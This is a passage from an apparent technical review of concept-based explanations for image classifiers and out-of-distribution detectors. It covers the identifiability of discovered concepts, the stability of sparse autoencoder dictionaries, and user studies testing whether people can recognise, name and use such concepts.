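This limit applies only partly to the monitor of clinical notes, because its stream includes the doctors' edits. If doctors started correcting the kinds of drafts they used to accept, the monitor could detect the change even if the drafts stayed the same. Other systems can get similar information by having someone label a small random sample. A model with 90% accuracy should get about 18 of 20 cases right, but if its accuracy fell by 52 points, it would get only seven or eight right. Detecting a three-point fall reliably would take several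 hundred labels.

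## What the objectives leave undetermined

Two concept sets can have the same completeness and separability and still give different explanations for why an input was flagged. With one set, a user might learn that an image labelled "collie" was flagged because it has too little fur. With the other, the user might learn that the image lacks a blend of fur and snout that has no everyday name.

### Mixing the concepts

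Let $C$ be the matrix whose columns are the $m$ concept vectors, so that a patch with activations $\phi$ has the concept scores $v = C^T\phi$. Now mix the concept vectors with any invertible matrix $A$. The new set is $C' = CA$ and its scores are $v' = A^T v$. Every network $g$ that rebuilds activations from the old scores has a counterpart for the new ones:

$$g'(v') = g\big((A^T)^{-1} v'\big).$$

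A new map can undo the mixing and then apply $g$. The rebuilt activations are then identical, so the classifier and the detector give the same outputs. Completeness is the best result over all possible $g$, so it is the same for both sets of concepts. The argument also covers the small network that Choi and colleagues trained, because its first layer is linear and can absorb $(A^T)^{-1}$. Their likelihood, score-matching and reconstruction terms depend only on the rebuilt activations, so the mixing doesn't change them.

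Completeness thus depends only on the space that the concept vectors span. With 100 concepts, $A$ has 10,000 entries, and requiring every concept vector to have length 1 removes only 100 degrees of freedom.

One might expect separability to settle the matter, since it uses the concept scores directly. Suppose each input has one signed score per concept, such as the average over its patches. Mixing turns the scatter matrices into $A^T S_w A$ and $A^T S_b A$, and

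$$\text{tr}\big((A^T S_w A)^{-1} A^T S_b A\big) = \text{tr}\big(A^{-1} S_w^{-1} S_b A\big) = \text{tr}\big(S_w^{-1} S_b\big).$$

The last step holds because moving a factor from one end of a product to the other doesn't change the trace. So both sets also have the same separability.

Suppose the two concepts are fur and snout, two accepted images have the scores (5, 3) and (7, 3), and two flagged images have (3, 1) and (3, 3). The group means differ by 3 for fur and 1 for snout, and each concept has a within-group scatter of 2, so separability is $9/2 + 1/2 = 5$. Replacing the concepts with their sum and difference gives the accepted images the scores (8, 2) and (10, 4), and the flagged images (4, 2) and (6, 0). The means now differ by 4 and 2, and each within-group scatter is 4, so separability is still $16/4 + 4/4 = 5$. Scaling the new vectors to length 1 would not change this. A bar chart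 of the first pair would show that the flagged images mainly lack fur. A chart of the second pair would show a shortage of "fur plus snout" and a smaller shortage of "fur minus snout", which is correct but hard to use.

The 2023 method does not have this exact symmetry because it keeps the largest absolute score over all patches. Suppose one image has a single patch with fur 5 and snout 3, while another has fur 5 in one patch and snout 3 in a different patch. All other scores are zero. The largest fur and snout scores are 5 and 3 in both images, but the largest sum and difference scores are 8 and 2 in the first image and 5 and 5 in the second. No matrix can therefore convert the fur and snout maxima into the sum and difference maxima, so separability can favour some directions over others. It favours those whose maxima differ most between accepted and flagged images, whether or not people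 have a word for them.

The thresholding in Yeh and colleagues' original completeness score also breaks the symmetry. If a patch scores 1 for fur and 3 for snout, the fur score minus the snout score is −2, which the threshold sets to zero, so $g$ may be unable to recover the two scores.

Readable directions mostly have to come from other terms, such as coherence or sparsity. Suppose some patches show only fur, with activations (1, 0), and others only snout, with (0, 1). The original concept vectors have an inner product of 1 with their nearest patches, while the sum and difference, scaled to length 1, reach only 0.71, so the coherence term favours fur and snout. A sparsity penalty does too, since each patch then needs one active concept instead of two. The overlap penalty doesn't distinguish the two pairs of vectors, because both are perpendicular. If nearly every patch instead shows a furry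 snout, coherence and sparsity both favour the sum.

### When the answer is unique

Leaving aside any particular objective, one can ask when the data determine the concepts at all. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, assume that a known number of properties $z$ generated each image and that the network encodes them linearly, as $e = Dz$ with an invertible matrix $D$. A method identifies the properties if its concept scores must equal $z$ apart from order and scale. They give four sets of conditions under which this is possible:

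| Method | Distribution of the properties | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The network encodes them in perpendicular directions |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, at most one of them Gaussian | None |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Any | Each property affects different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | Any | The effects on the pixels are perpendicular, and their relative sizes vary between images |

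ICA looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent. It fails for Gaussian properties because two independent Gaussians with equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Their sum and difference, for example, are also independent, so the original pair cannot be identified from the data.

The last two methods, which Leemann and colleagues introduced, use information about which pixels each concept score responds to. They also require the network to ignore any change in the image that does not come from one of the properties. When artificial images met one method's conditions exactly, that method recovered the properties perfectly. Photographs rarely meet these conditions. For example, the colour of a dog's fur changes pixels on its snout, so fur colour and snout shape do not affect disjoint sets of pixels.

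Correlation between properties does the most damage in practice. In the experiment closest to the classifiers discussed here, Leemann and colleagues trained a network to sort computer-generated scenes into eight classes. They then correlated two of the scenes' six properties, the colours of the floor and the background. The table gives a score from 0 to 1 for how closely each concept corresponds to exactly one property:

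| Method | No correlation | Moderate | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |

Correlation cut ICA's score by half. Searching for disjoint mechanisms worked best on the correlated data, but it always scored far below what ICA had achieved without correlation. The scores in the last column probably recover partly because two nearly identical properties behave like one, which makes the problem easier.

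This matters for OOD detection because an unfamiliar input may break a correlation that held throughout the training data. In a set of animal photographs, nearly all the fur belongs to animals with snouts, so a concept that merges fur and snouts would work well on ID images. A photograph of a fur coat would then get a middling score on the merged concept, and the user could not tell whether the fur or the snout was missing. Leemann and colleagues describe a real case in which a classifier mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most of the jack-o'-lanterns in its training data had dark backgrounds. An explanation can make sense of this error only if it treats darkness and the lantern as separate concepts.

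### Whether a second run finds the same concepts

An SAE starts from random weights, so one can train it again with a different random seed and compare the dictionaries. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, did this for several vision models. They paired each direction in one dictionary with one in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible, and called this average stability. For DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, dictionaries of 2,000 concepts gave these results:

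| Method | Stability | Variation in activations explained |
|---|---|---|
| Top-$k$ SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Convex matrix factorisation (an older method) | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

An average stability of about 0.5 could mean that half the concepts survive a rerun and half are new, which is roughly how Fel and colleagues read it, or that every concept shifts partway. They do show one specific loss, where the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 to its closest match in the other.

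The proposed remedy is the archetypal SAE, which requires every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations (in practice, of 32,000 cluster centres). A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule. Stability rose to 0.927 with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

A follow-up in June 2026 undercut the result. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that all the archetypal runs start from the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries are identical before training begins. They separated the starting point from the constraint, using DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits. Distance here is one minus the average cosine similarity, so lower means more alike:

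| Training | Distance between runs | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

An ordinary SAE with the shared starting point was more repeatable than the archetypal SAE. In a language model, archetypal runs were also tested with different starting points. The distance between those runs fell to about 0.35 during training, while the distance between ordinary SAEs fell to about 0.17.

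I find the objection convincing. Fixing the random seed would make any method repeatable without showing that the data favour one dictionary over another. The vision test covered only one class of images, though, and Brzozowski and Chung did not try other settings. They also leave open whether the constraint has other benefits. Fel and colleagues had tested whether SAEs could recover the objects in four-object collages. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE reached an accuracy of 0.945, against 0.814 for the top-$k$ version. With 9 to 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung propose tying each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction instead, and report better agreement between seeds.

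Training runs may often differ in which directions they find within the same space, as the mixing argument would suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, differing only in their seed, on the language model GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. But the unstable features from different runs spanned much the same subspace. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 shared a plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

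Even after ten billion tokens of training, about 8% of the features were still unstable. Allowing more active features raised the unstable share from 5.3% with 32 active features to 11.8% with 80. With a sparsity penalty instead of top-$k$, the share was below 1%, but reconstruction was poorer. Larger dictionaries may also be less repeatable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of the features had a match in a second run when the dictionary held 512, but only 54.5% did when it held 32,768 and allowed twice as many active features.

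This instability probably affects a detector's explanations more than its accuracy. Two dictionaries that span the same space could flag the same images but give the user different lists of features. In GPT-2, removing unstable features harmed reconstruction far less than removing stable ones. A practical precaution is to train several SAEs and show users only the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the features that recurred across many runs, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

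### Properties missing from the vocabulary

A stable vocabulary can still lack a concept for whatever makes an input unfamiliar. Suppose the concept vectors are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$. An ID image with activations $(2, 1, 0)$ and an OOD image with activations $(2, 1, 5)$ have the same concept scores. A detector that uses the third coordinate can flag the second image, but comparing concept scores cannot explain the flag. Training on ID data makes such gaps likely, because directions in which ID activations hardly vary contribute little to reconstruction or classification. Detection completeness would reveal the gap only if the OOD test images varied in that direction. The same limit applies to SAEs such as SAID's, whose labels fitted OOD images less well.

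Choi and a partly different team took up missing concepts in a related setting. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, studied classifiers that see only concept scores, computed from a large pretrained network. They distinguish three ways in which such a classifier can fail on shifted data:

- Noise or blur changes the concept scores, although the content is the same.
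- The concept scores change correctly, but the classifier relied on a concept that no longer goes with the class, such as water behind a waterbird.
- The concept set is incomplete, so no classifier could predict consistently from its scores on both the old and the new data.

The CONDA method responds to each failure with one step. It adjusts the concept vectors until each class's scores resemble those from training, then refits the classifier's weights, then learns a few additional "residual" concepts. These should improve the predictions, resemble their nearest images and overlap little with existing concepts. The new data have no labels, so CONDA runs two other classifiers built on the same pretrained network and takes provisional labels from whichever is more confident.

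In one test, the classifier had to tell landbirds from waterbirds after the backgrounds had changed. The original vocabulary described backgrounds and had no concepts for birds. CONDA added five concepts, and an automatic labelling method named three of them feathers, wings and beak. This is good evidence that a method can find missing concepts without concept labels, but weaker evidence that the added concepts improve predictions. On shifts of this type, refitting the weights alone worked about as well as all three steps together, and sometimes better. The refitted classifier also began to count land as evidence for a waterbird, which fits the new photographs but still relies on the background, an unreliable cue.

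The provisional labels limit what CONDA can achieve. The table shows accuracy for concepts discovered with Yeh's method, beside the accuracy of the two classifiers that supply the labels. One of these compares images with class names, and the other learned from the original training data:

| Shifted data | Before CONDA | After CONDA | Class-name classifier | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
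| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 85.1% | 66.7% | 84.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 72.3% | 70.8% | 51.9% | 55.3% |
| Tissue from another hospital | 95.0% | 92.5% | 84.6% | 93.7% |
| Birds on changed backgrounds | 45.0% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 54.1% |
| Objects in changed contexts | 90.5% | 93.8% | 94.7% | 80.4% |

Adaptation lowered accuracy on the first three datasets, where both label sources were worse than the classifier they were used to correct. It raised accuracy on the other two, where at least one source was better than the classifier.

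CONDA also assumes that every image belongs to a known class. An image of a new species would get the provisional label of a known one, and training would fit the residual concepts to that wrong label. A version for OOD detection, which Choi and colleagues did not test, would need to learn concepts from flagged images without assigning them to a known class.

### Concepts for the background

A concept can also be complete, stable and easy to name but describe the wrong part of the image. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) cites a network that learned its own concepts from dash-camera footage. Those concepts mostly captured background features rather than red lights and stop lights, which matter far more for driving. Contrastive training, which teaches a network to treat altered copies of an image as alike, reduced the problem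 but did not eliminate it.

The survey covers networks that learn concepts while they learn their task. When a method instead extracts concepts from a finished classifier, it may find a background concept such as grass for two reasons. The classifier may rely on the grass, in which case a complete concept set should include it and the user has learned about a flaw in the classifier. Or the classifier may rely on the animal, and the method has found a direction for grass, which happens to appear with the animal. Measuring completeness cannot distinguish these cases if grass and the animal always occur together in the data. Testing the classifier on photographs of the same animals on snow or sand could, because its accuracy would drop only if it had relied on the grass.

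Sinha and Zhang also report that images of the same class often share few of the discovered concepts, even when the network classifies them accurately. This would make it even harder for a class profile to match any single image closely.

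## Can people recognise and name the discovered concepts?

Even if a concept has a high coherence score, people looking at its example images may not notice what the images share, or may describe it differently from one another. To test this, researchers usually show participants the images or image segments that express the concept most strongly, and give them a task that should be easy if the examples have something visible in common.

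### Finding the odd one out

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's concepts by giving 30 people an intruder test. Each question showed six images, and participants had to pick the one that did not belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts, and 15 used concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants answered 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the others correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

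Both scores are so close to 100% that the test could hardly have shown one kind of concept to be clearer than the other. The scores also depend on the choice of intruder. If five segments show a wheel, a plate, a clock, a coin and a button, and the sixth shows a patch of grass, nearly everyone will pick the grass. The concept would look coherent even if participants had no clear idea what concept the other five were meant to show.

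*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) used a similar test for its Learnable Concept-Based Model, a classifier that learns its own concepts during training. Each of the 72 participants answered 18 questions, half about this model and half about BotCL, an older classifier of the same type. The intruder questions showed five images, so chance was 20%, and answering "None" counted as a mistake. Participants did better with the new model's concepts, and the largest gain was 25%.

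Another weakness of intruder tests is that people can answer correctly without recognising the concept. In one of the paper's sample questions, the intruder is the only bird among the five images and also the only black animal, so someone could pick it for its colour even if the concept is about the kind of animal.

### Telling apart the concepts of one class

An intruder test examines one concept at a time, so it can't show whether two concepts look the same. ACE sometimes finds such duplicates. For one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with high importance scores, and each could pass an intruder test.

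Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2021) designed a harder task in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Participants saw an image with one region highlighted and five sets of example images, each showing a different concept from the same class. They had to choose the set that matched the region. If a dog's eye was highlighted, for example, the wrong sets might show mouths and ears rather than grass. Random guessing would again be correct 20% of the time.

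The study compared three ways of finding concept vectors: PCA, k-means clustering as a stand-in for ACE, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). NMF rebuilds activations by adding up directions, like PCA, but allows no negative numbers in the directions or in their strengths. The 157 participants, recruited online, each worked with one method and one network. The table shows the share of correct matches:

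| Network and data | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three cases, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. PCA preserved the networks' predictions slightly better than NMF did. People can therefore understand one concept set much better than another even when both are about equally faithful to the classifier. This is expected if mixing the concept vectors leaves completeness unchanged.

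In the first row of the table, the PCA group matched only 38% of the regions correctly but reported an average confidence of 78%, as high as the NMF group's. A survey that only asked people whether they understood the concepts would therefore have missed the difference in accuracy between the groups.

Zhang and colleagues left out participants who scored below 20%, which makes all the results look slightly better. Someone who guesses on all 15 questions gets three right on average, but guessers who pass the cut-off average four, or 27%. PCA's score of 38% is therefore closer to guessing than it seems.

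### Recognisable but indistinguishable concepts

Grobrügge and colleagues used nearly the same matching task to compare ACE, the subspace method of Vielhaben and colleagues (MCD) and their own variant of MCD, called HU-MCD. The variant first cuts images into objects and parts with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, and then clusters the pieces. Each of 41 participants judged five images per method. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words:

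| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable and given a name of their own | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of names for the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of names for different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

ACE scored 99% in its own intruder test but 43% here. The networks and classes were different, but much of the gap is probably because the wrong answer choices here showed other concepts from the same class. These can be harder to rule out. For example, a van's wheel is harder to tell from its bumper than from the sky.

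MCD's results show why recognition alone is not enough. Participants recognised half of its concepts but matched fewer than a third of the images correctly. The names they gave to different concepts were almost as similar as the names different people gave to the same concept. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class looked very similar. If a detector's explanation listed three such concepts, a user might recognise a dog in all of them and learn nothing about what was unusual.

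The three methods also display their concepts differently, which makes the comparison less direct. HU-MCD shows outlined objects and parts, while MCD highlights blocky regions from a coarse grid. Grobrügge and colleagues credit the clearer concepts to the segmentation network, which was trained on outlines that people had checked or drawn. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better pictures rather than better concept vectors. Displaying every method's concepts with the same outlines would separate these two effects.

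The chance score is also harder to determine than in the earlier study, because participants could choose up to three of the five sets. If an answer counted as correct whenever it included the right set, someone who always picked three at random would score 60% on average.

De Santis and colleagues gave participants a related task: they saw four images of a concept and chose a fifth that matched. Their model beat BotCL by up to 64%. The wrong answers showed other concepts from the same dataset, but not necessarily from the same class. In their example, the four images show corals, so a participant only has to find another coral.

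### Naming without a list

If people name a concept in their own words, researchers don't have to choose wrong answers to offer them. In a second experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people four segments of an ACE concept beside four random segments from the same class, and asked which set was more meaningful. Participants chose the concept 96% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% of the descriptions used one of the two most common words.

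Whether this counts as good agreement depends on how precise a name has to be. For one concept, 19 people wrote "person" or "human", and eight wrote "face" or "head". They had all plainly looked at the same thing, but a user who expects the concept to respond to people would be surprised if it stayed inactive for someone photographed from behind.

Later studies used word embeddings, which place words with related meanings close together, to measure how closely people's names for a concept agreed. Zhang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.59 between names for the same NMF concept on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, compared with 0.52 for PCA. These numbers mean little by themselves, because names for parts of the same kind of object will be somewhat similar anyway. Grobrügge and colleagues provided a baseline by also comparing names for different concepts of the same class. For HU-MCD,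 the similarity was 0.49 for names of the same concept and 0.28 for names of different concepts.

Participants also need a way to say that they see no pattern. De Santis and colleagues told participants to write "no pattern" in that case, and found that names for their model's concepts were more similar than names for BotCL's, by up to 0.35. "No pattern" answers need to be analysed separately, because ten people who all write this give identical answers but agree only that the concept is unclear.

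### Choosing from a list

Giving participants a fixed list of phrases makes their answers easier to compare. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used such a list to test BotCL. Participants saw images with the concept's region highlighted and selected the phrases that described it best, or "None of them" if they found nothing consistent. The researchers recruited 20 people per concept for handwritten digits and 30 for bird photographs.

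Zhang and colleagues had warned against such lists. An uncertain participant can pick the closest label available, which makes the concept look more interpretable than it is. Wang and colleagues provided two useful comparisons that help to judge the size of this effect. They marked meaningful regions by hand in the same images, and they also made random scribbles. The results for birds were:

| Highlighted regions | Responses that chose a phrase | Agreement between participants | Overlap between concepts |
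|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by hand | 94.9% | 0.595 | 0.512 |
| BotCL | 87.4% | 0.530 | 0.549 |
| Random scribbles | 21.2% | 0.198 | 0.574 |

Participants chose "None of them" for 79% of the scribbles, so they were evidently willing to use it when no phrase fit. BotCL's concepts also did much better than the scribbles in the first two columns. On digits, people found a phrase 82.5% of the time for these concepts and 12.2% of the time for scribbles.

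The agreement score must exclude "None of them" answers, because most people gave that answer for the scribbles, and including it would have raised the scribbles' score from 0.198 to at least 0.62. So a concept could have high agreement even if only a few participants found a phrase for it. Among people who chose a phrase for the random scribbles, about one pair in five chose the same one, which gives an idea of how much agreement the list itself can create.

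The last column measures how similar the answers for different concepts were, so lower is better. On this measure, BotCL is closer to the scribbles than to the hand-marked regions, though Wang and colleagues describe its scores as close to those of the hand-marked regions. As with MCD, people could find words for individual concepts but had more trouble telling them apart.

BotCL looks weaker in the study by De Santis and colleagues, where participants had to name the concepts in their own words. The list may explain part of the difference, but the training may too. De Santis and colleagues trained BotCL themselves on other datasets, and on two of them its better version classified only about a third of the images correctly, so it may not have learned clear concepts there.

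### Judging an automatic name

A detector with thousands of SAE features needs automatic names, which can fail in two ways. The images that activate a feature may have nothing in common, or they may share a clear property that the name doesn't describe. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) asked about these two problems separately in *Discover-then-Name*.

They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on CLIP and named each feature after whichever of 20,000 common English words lay closest to the feature's direction in CLIP's space. In the user study, they showed participants 12 strongly activating images for each feature, four from each of three datasets, together with the feature's name. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the images shared a concept, and then whether the name fitted. Participants could also answer "Not Applicable" to the second question.

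The survey covered 15 SAE features and, for comparison, nine of CLIP's ordinary neurons. Rao and colleagues drew five of the features at random from the 2,000 whose directions were closest to their names, five from the 2,000 furthest away, and five from those in between. The 22 respondents, recruited internally, rated the SAE features as more consistent than the neurons. Features whose directions matched their names less closely got lower ratings, and some in the furthest group seemed to have no consistent meaning.

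Other features were consistent but badly named, sometimes because the vocabulary had no suitable word. Two features received the name "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those phrases to the vocabulary gave the features different names. When Rao and colleagues instead removed "bridge", the features became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a famous arch bridge and a famous suspension bridge respectively. A user told that a photograph contained too little "lisbon" would probably not guess that this referred to suspension bridges.

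Unlike the matching tasks, these ratings have no correct answer and no chance level. Participants also saw the name while they decided whether the images shared a concept. The word "window" could lead someone to notice windows in photographs that seem unrelated, while a poor name would not help. This could explain some of the link between consistency and how well the name matched. Showing the name only after participants had judged the images would prevent this.

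### The concepts and images that people never see

Most of the studies tested only a favourable selection of concepts. Zhang and colleagues used the five concepts with the largest weights for a class, and Grobrügge and colleagues chose from the ten most influential. This makes sense for explanations that show only the top concepts, but it leaves the rest largely untested. Ghorbani and colleagues report that ACE occasionally returned incoherent concepts, though never among a class's five most important.

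Some methods also filter concepts automatically. *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, by Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, was presented at a 2026 workshop on explainable computer vision. Its method crops the image regions to which a network responds and finds concepts among them with NMF. It discards a concept if the activations of its 50 strongest patches have an average cosine similarity below 0.5, and can merge concepts whose vectors have a similarity above 0.85. This left 4 to 12 concepts per class. In the user study, these concepts were more understandable and coherent than those of other extraction methods, and their fidelity was comparable in a separate test that removed concepts from images.

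Filtering is useful in practice because it removes noise from explanations. However, removing the least coherent concepts should make almost any method look more coherent. Applying the same filter to the competing methods would show whether cropping by activation also helps.

The choice of images is a more serious problem for detection. ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster, and De Santis and colleagues illustrate a concept with the seven training images that activate it most. People may agree perfectly on what these images show without learning what a weaker activation means. In one example from De Santis and colleagues, a concept whose most strongly activating images show trucks was also active for a photograph of a turtle. Rao and colleagues mention a feature named "plane" that was active for an airport terminal, and suspect that CLIP has learned to associate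 the two.

None of the studies fully controlled for this. Zhang and colleagues came closest, because their highlighted regions came from new images rather than the examples on display. But they picked these from the 10% of test images that activated the concept most strongly. Rao and colleagues varied how well a feature matched its name, but still showed only the images that activated it most. One solution would be to draw pairs of images from the whole range of activations and ask people which one expresses the concept more strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and people who understand a concept only from its extreme examples would do well on extreme pairs and badly on the others.

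### Agreeing on a name for something the model ignores

People can also agree on a property that has no effect on the model's predictions. Yeh and colleagues could check for this in their experiment with artificial images, because only five of the 15 shapes affected the labels. They recruited 20 graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning and gave each two of five methods to judge, so eight students judged each method. For every concept, a student saw the ten closest examples and chose which of the 15 shapes was most common in them.

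| Method | Relevant shapes found, out of 5 | Answers that matched the majority, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| K-means | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ACE | 3.0 | 4.6 |

With ACE, the students nearly always agreed on what they saw, but their answers included on average only three of the five relevant shapes. Random answers would include about 1.5. If the study had measured only agreement, ACE would have scored almost as well as the new method.

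Nobody knows the correct concepts for real photographs in advance, so researchers have to test the concepts' influence on the classifier separately. For the class "tailed frog", HU-MCD found a concept made up of human hands. Anyone could name it, but, as with grass in animal photographs, that doesn't show whether the classifier relies on it. Grobrügge and colleagues masked HU-MCD's concepts in order of estimated importance and found that the classifier's accuracy fell faster than with the concepts of ACE or MCD. This supports HU-MCD's importance scores in general, but it doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the hands.

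Rao and colleagues tested the names of features and their influence on predictions together. They trained a classifier to tell landbirds from waterbirds using only ten of their named features. In the training photographs, landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water, but the test photographs also included the opposite combinations. They then sorted the features by name into bird concepts, such as "sparrow" and "gull", and others, such as "forest" and "beach". Keeping only the bird concepts raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%, and removing them lowered it to 60.8%, so the names were accurate enough to guide a useful change to the model. However, this classifier has to use the named features because they are its only input, while the concepts in an explanation of an existing network or detector may not influence its output.

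### No one was asked about a detector

These studies all tested concepts from classifiers, except for Rao and colleagues' study, which used concepts from a general image model. The images came from the datasets used to train and test those models, or from large general collections. No participant was asked to interpret a detector's decision. The clinician who examined the medical detector's features saw OOD images but was not asked to explain why the detector had flagged or accepted them.

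People who can recognise a concept in familiar images may not be able to follow an OOD explanation that uses it, because these explanations often depend on a concept being weak or missing. Suppose a detector flags an image labelled "collie" because its score for fur is low. Someone who has seen ten patches of thick fur will know what a high score looks like, but may not be able to tell whether this animal has less fur than a typical collie.

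A direct test could pair a flagged image with an accepted one that has the same predicted label, and ask participants which contains less of the named concept. Guessing would again give 50%. The flagged images should include unfamiliar breeds of dog as well as scenes and textures. Otherwise, participants could score well by picking whichever image has no dog, even if the concept's name were wrong.

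## Do the concepts help people, and can a model judge in their place?

Someone can name every concept in an explanation and still not know what the model will do with the next image. Intruder and naming tests measure only whether people recognize the concepts. Testing whether people can use them to notice a model's mistakes or predict its outputs takes separate experiments. These are slow, so some researchers have replaced the participants with language models or existing annotations.

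### Spotting wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers in 19 studies with 50 participants each. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps of important regions. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image with prototypes, patches of training images that the model treats as typical of a class. None of the four learns concept vectors, but people interpret a prototype much as they interpret a concept's example patches, by working out what the patches have in common.

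In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. For classifiers of bird species, they believed 66% to 76% of the correct predictions, depending on the method, but also 54% to 67% of the wrong ones. If half the predictions were wrong, their accuracy would be only 52% to 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. However, no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the participants may simply have trusted the classifier.

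In the main task, participants saw a photograph with explanations for four possible species, whose names were hidden, and had to pick the correct species. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the classifier was correct, participants chose correctly in 71% of cases with GradCAM, 55% with ProtoPNet, 46% with BagNet and 34% with ProtoTree. When the classifier was wrong, which is when users most need explanations, participants chose correctly in only 26% of cases with GradCAM and 32% with BagNet.

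People's ratings of similarity also differed from the models' scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation between its similarity scores and participants' ratings of how well a prototype matched the image was only 0.06. Concept explanations could have the same problem.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE*'s test of prototypes because participants never saw the activation values and saw the prototypes sorted by class, which many of the models don't do. It also considers fine-grained ratings of vague qualities unreliable. These objections don't affect *HIVE*'s heatmap results.

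Participants nevertheless liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task, or 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one. A survey of preferences would have made the explanations look much more useful than they were.

### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps people predict a model's outputs. In a typical experiment, participants study some images together with the model's predictions. They then see new images and predict what the model will output, even if they think that output will be wrong. One group also sees explanations while studying, and a comparison group does not. Neither group sees them during the test, because an explanation can give away the output.

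Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, used this design to test discovered concepts. CRAFT applies NMF to the activations of image crops, and adds heatmaps that show where each concept appears in an image. The three tasks came from an earlier study with 1,150 participants. The first used a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, the second used leaves that untrained people find hard to classify, and the third used a classifier's confusing errors on two species of fox. The table shows how often participants predicted the output correctly, averaged over three sessions:

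| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| GradCAM heatmaps | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE concepts | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

Fel and colleagues divide each result by the accuracy without explanations to get a usefulness score. For CRAFT on huskies and wolves, the score is $94.5/61.6 = 1.53$, a large gain and the best evidence in this section that discovered concepts can help people. On leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15, but simple gradient heatmaps reached 1.13.

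On the foxes, people did worse with every kind of concept explanation than with no explanation, scoring close to the 50% expected from guessing. The concepts may have drawn attention to properties that both species share.

Concepts can be easy to recognize but not very useful. ACE's concepts did almost perfectly in the intruder test, but their usefulness scores here were only 1.15, 1.05 and 0.78.

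### How many concepts people can handle

Long explanations are another difficulty. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people and showed most of them photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 named concepts. These participants ticked the concepts they could see. The interface added up the weights of the ticked concepts to score four possible scenes, and the highest-scoring scene counted as the prediction of the classifier's output. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead.

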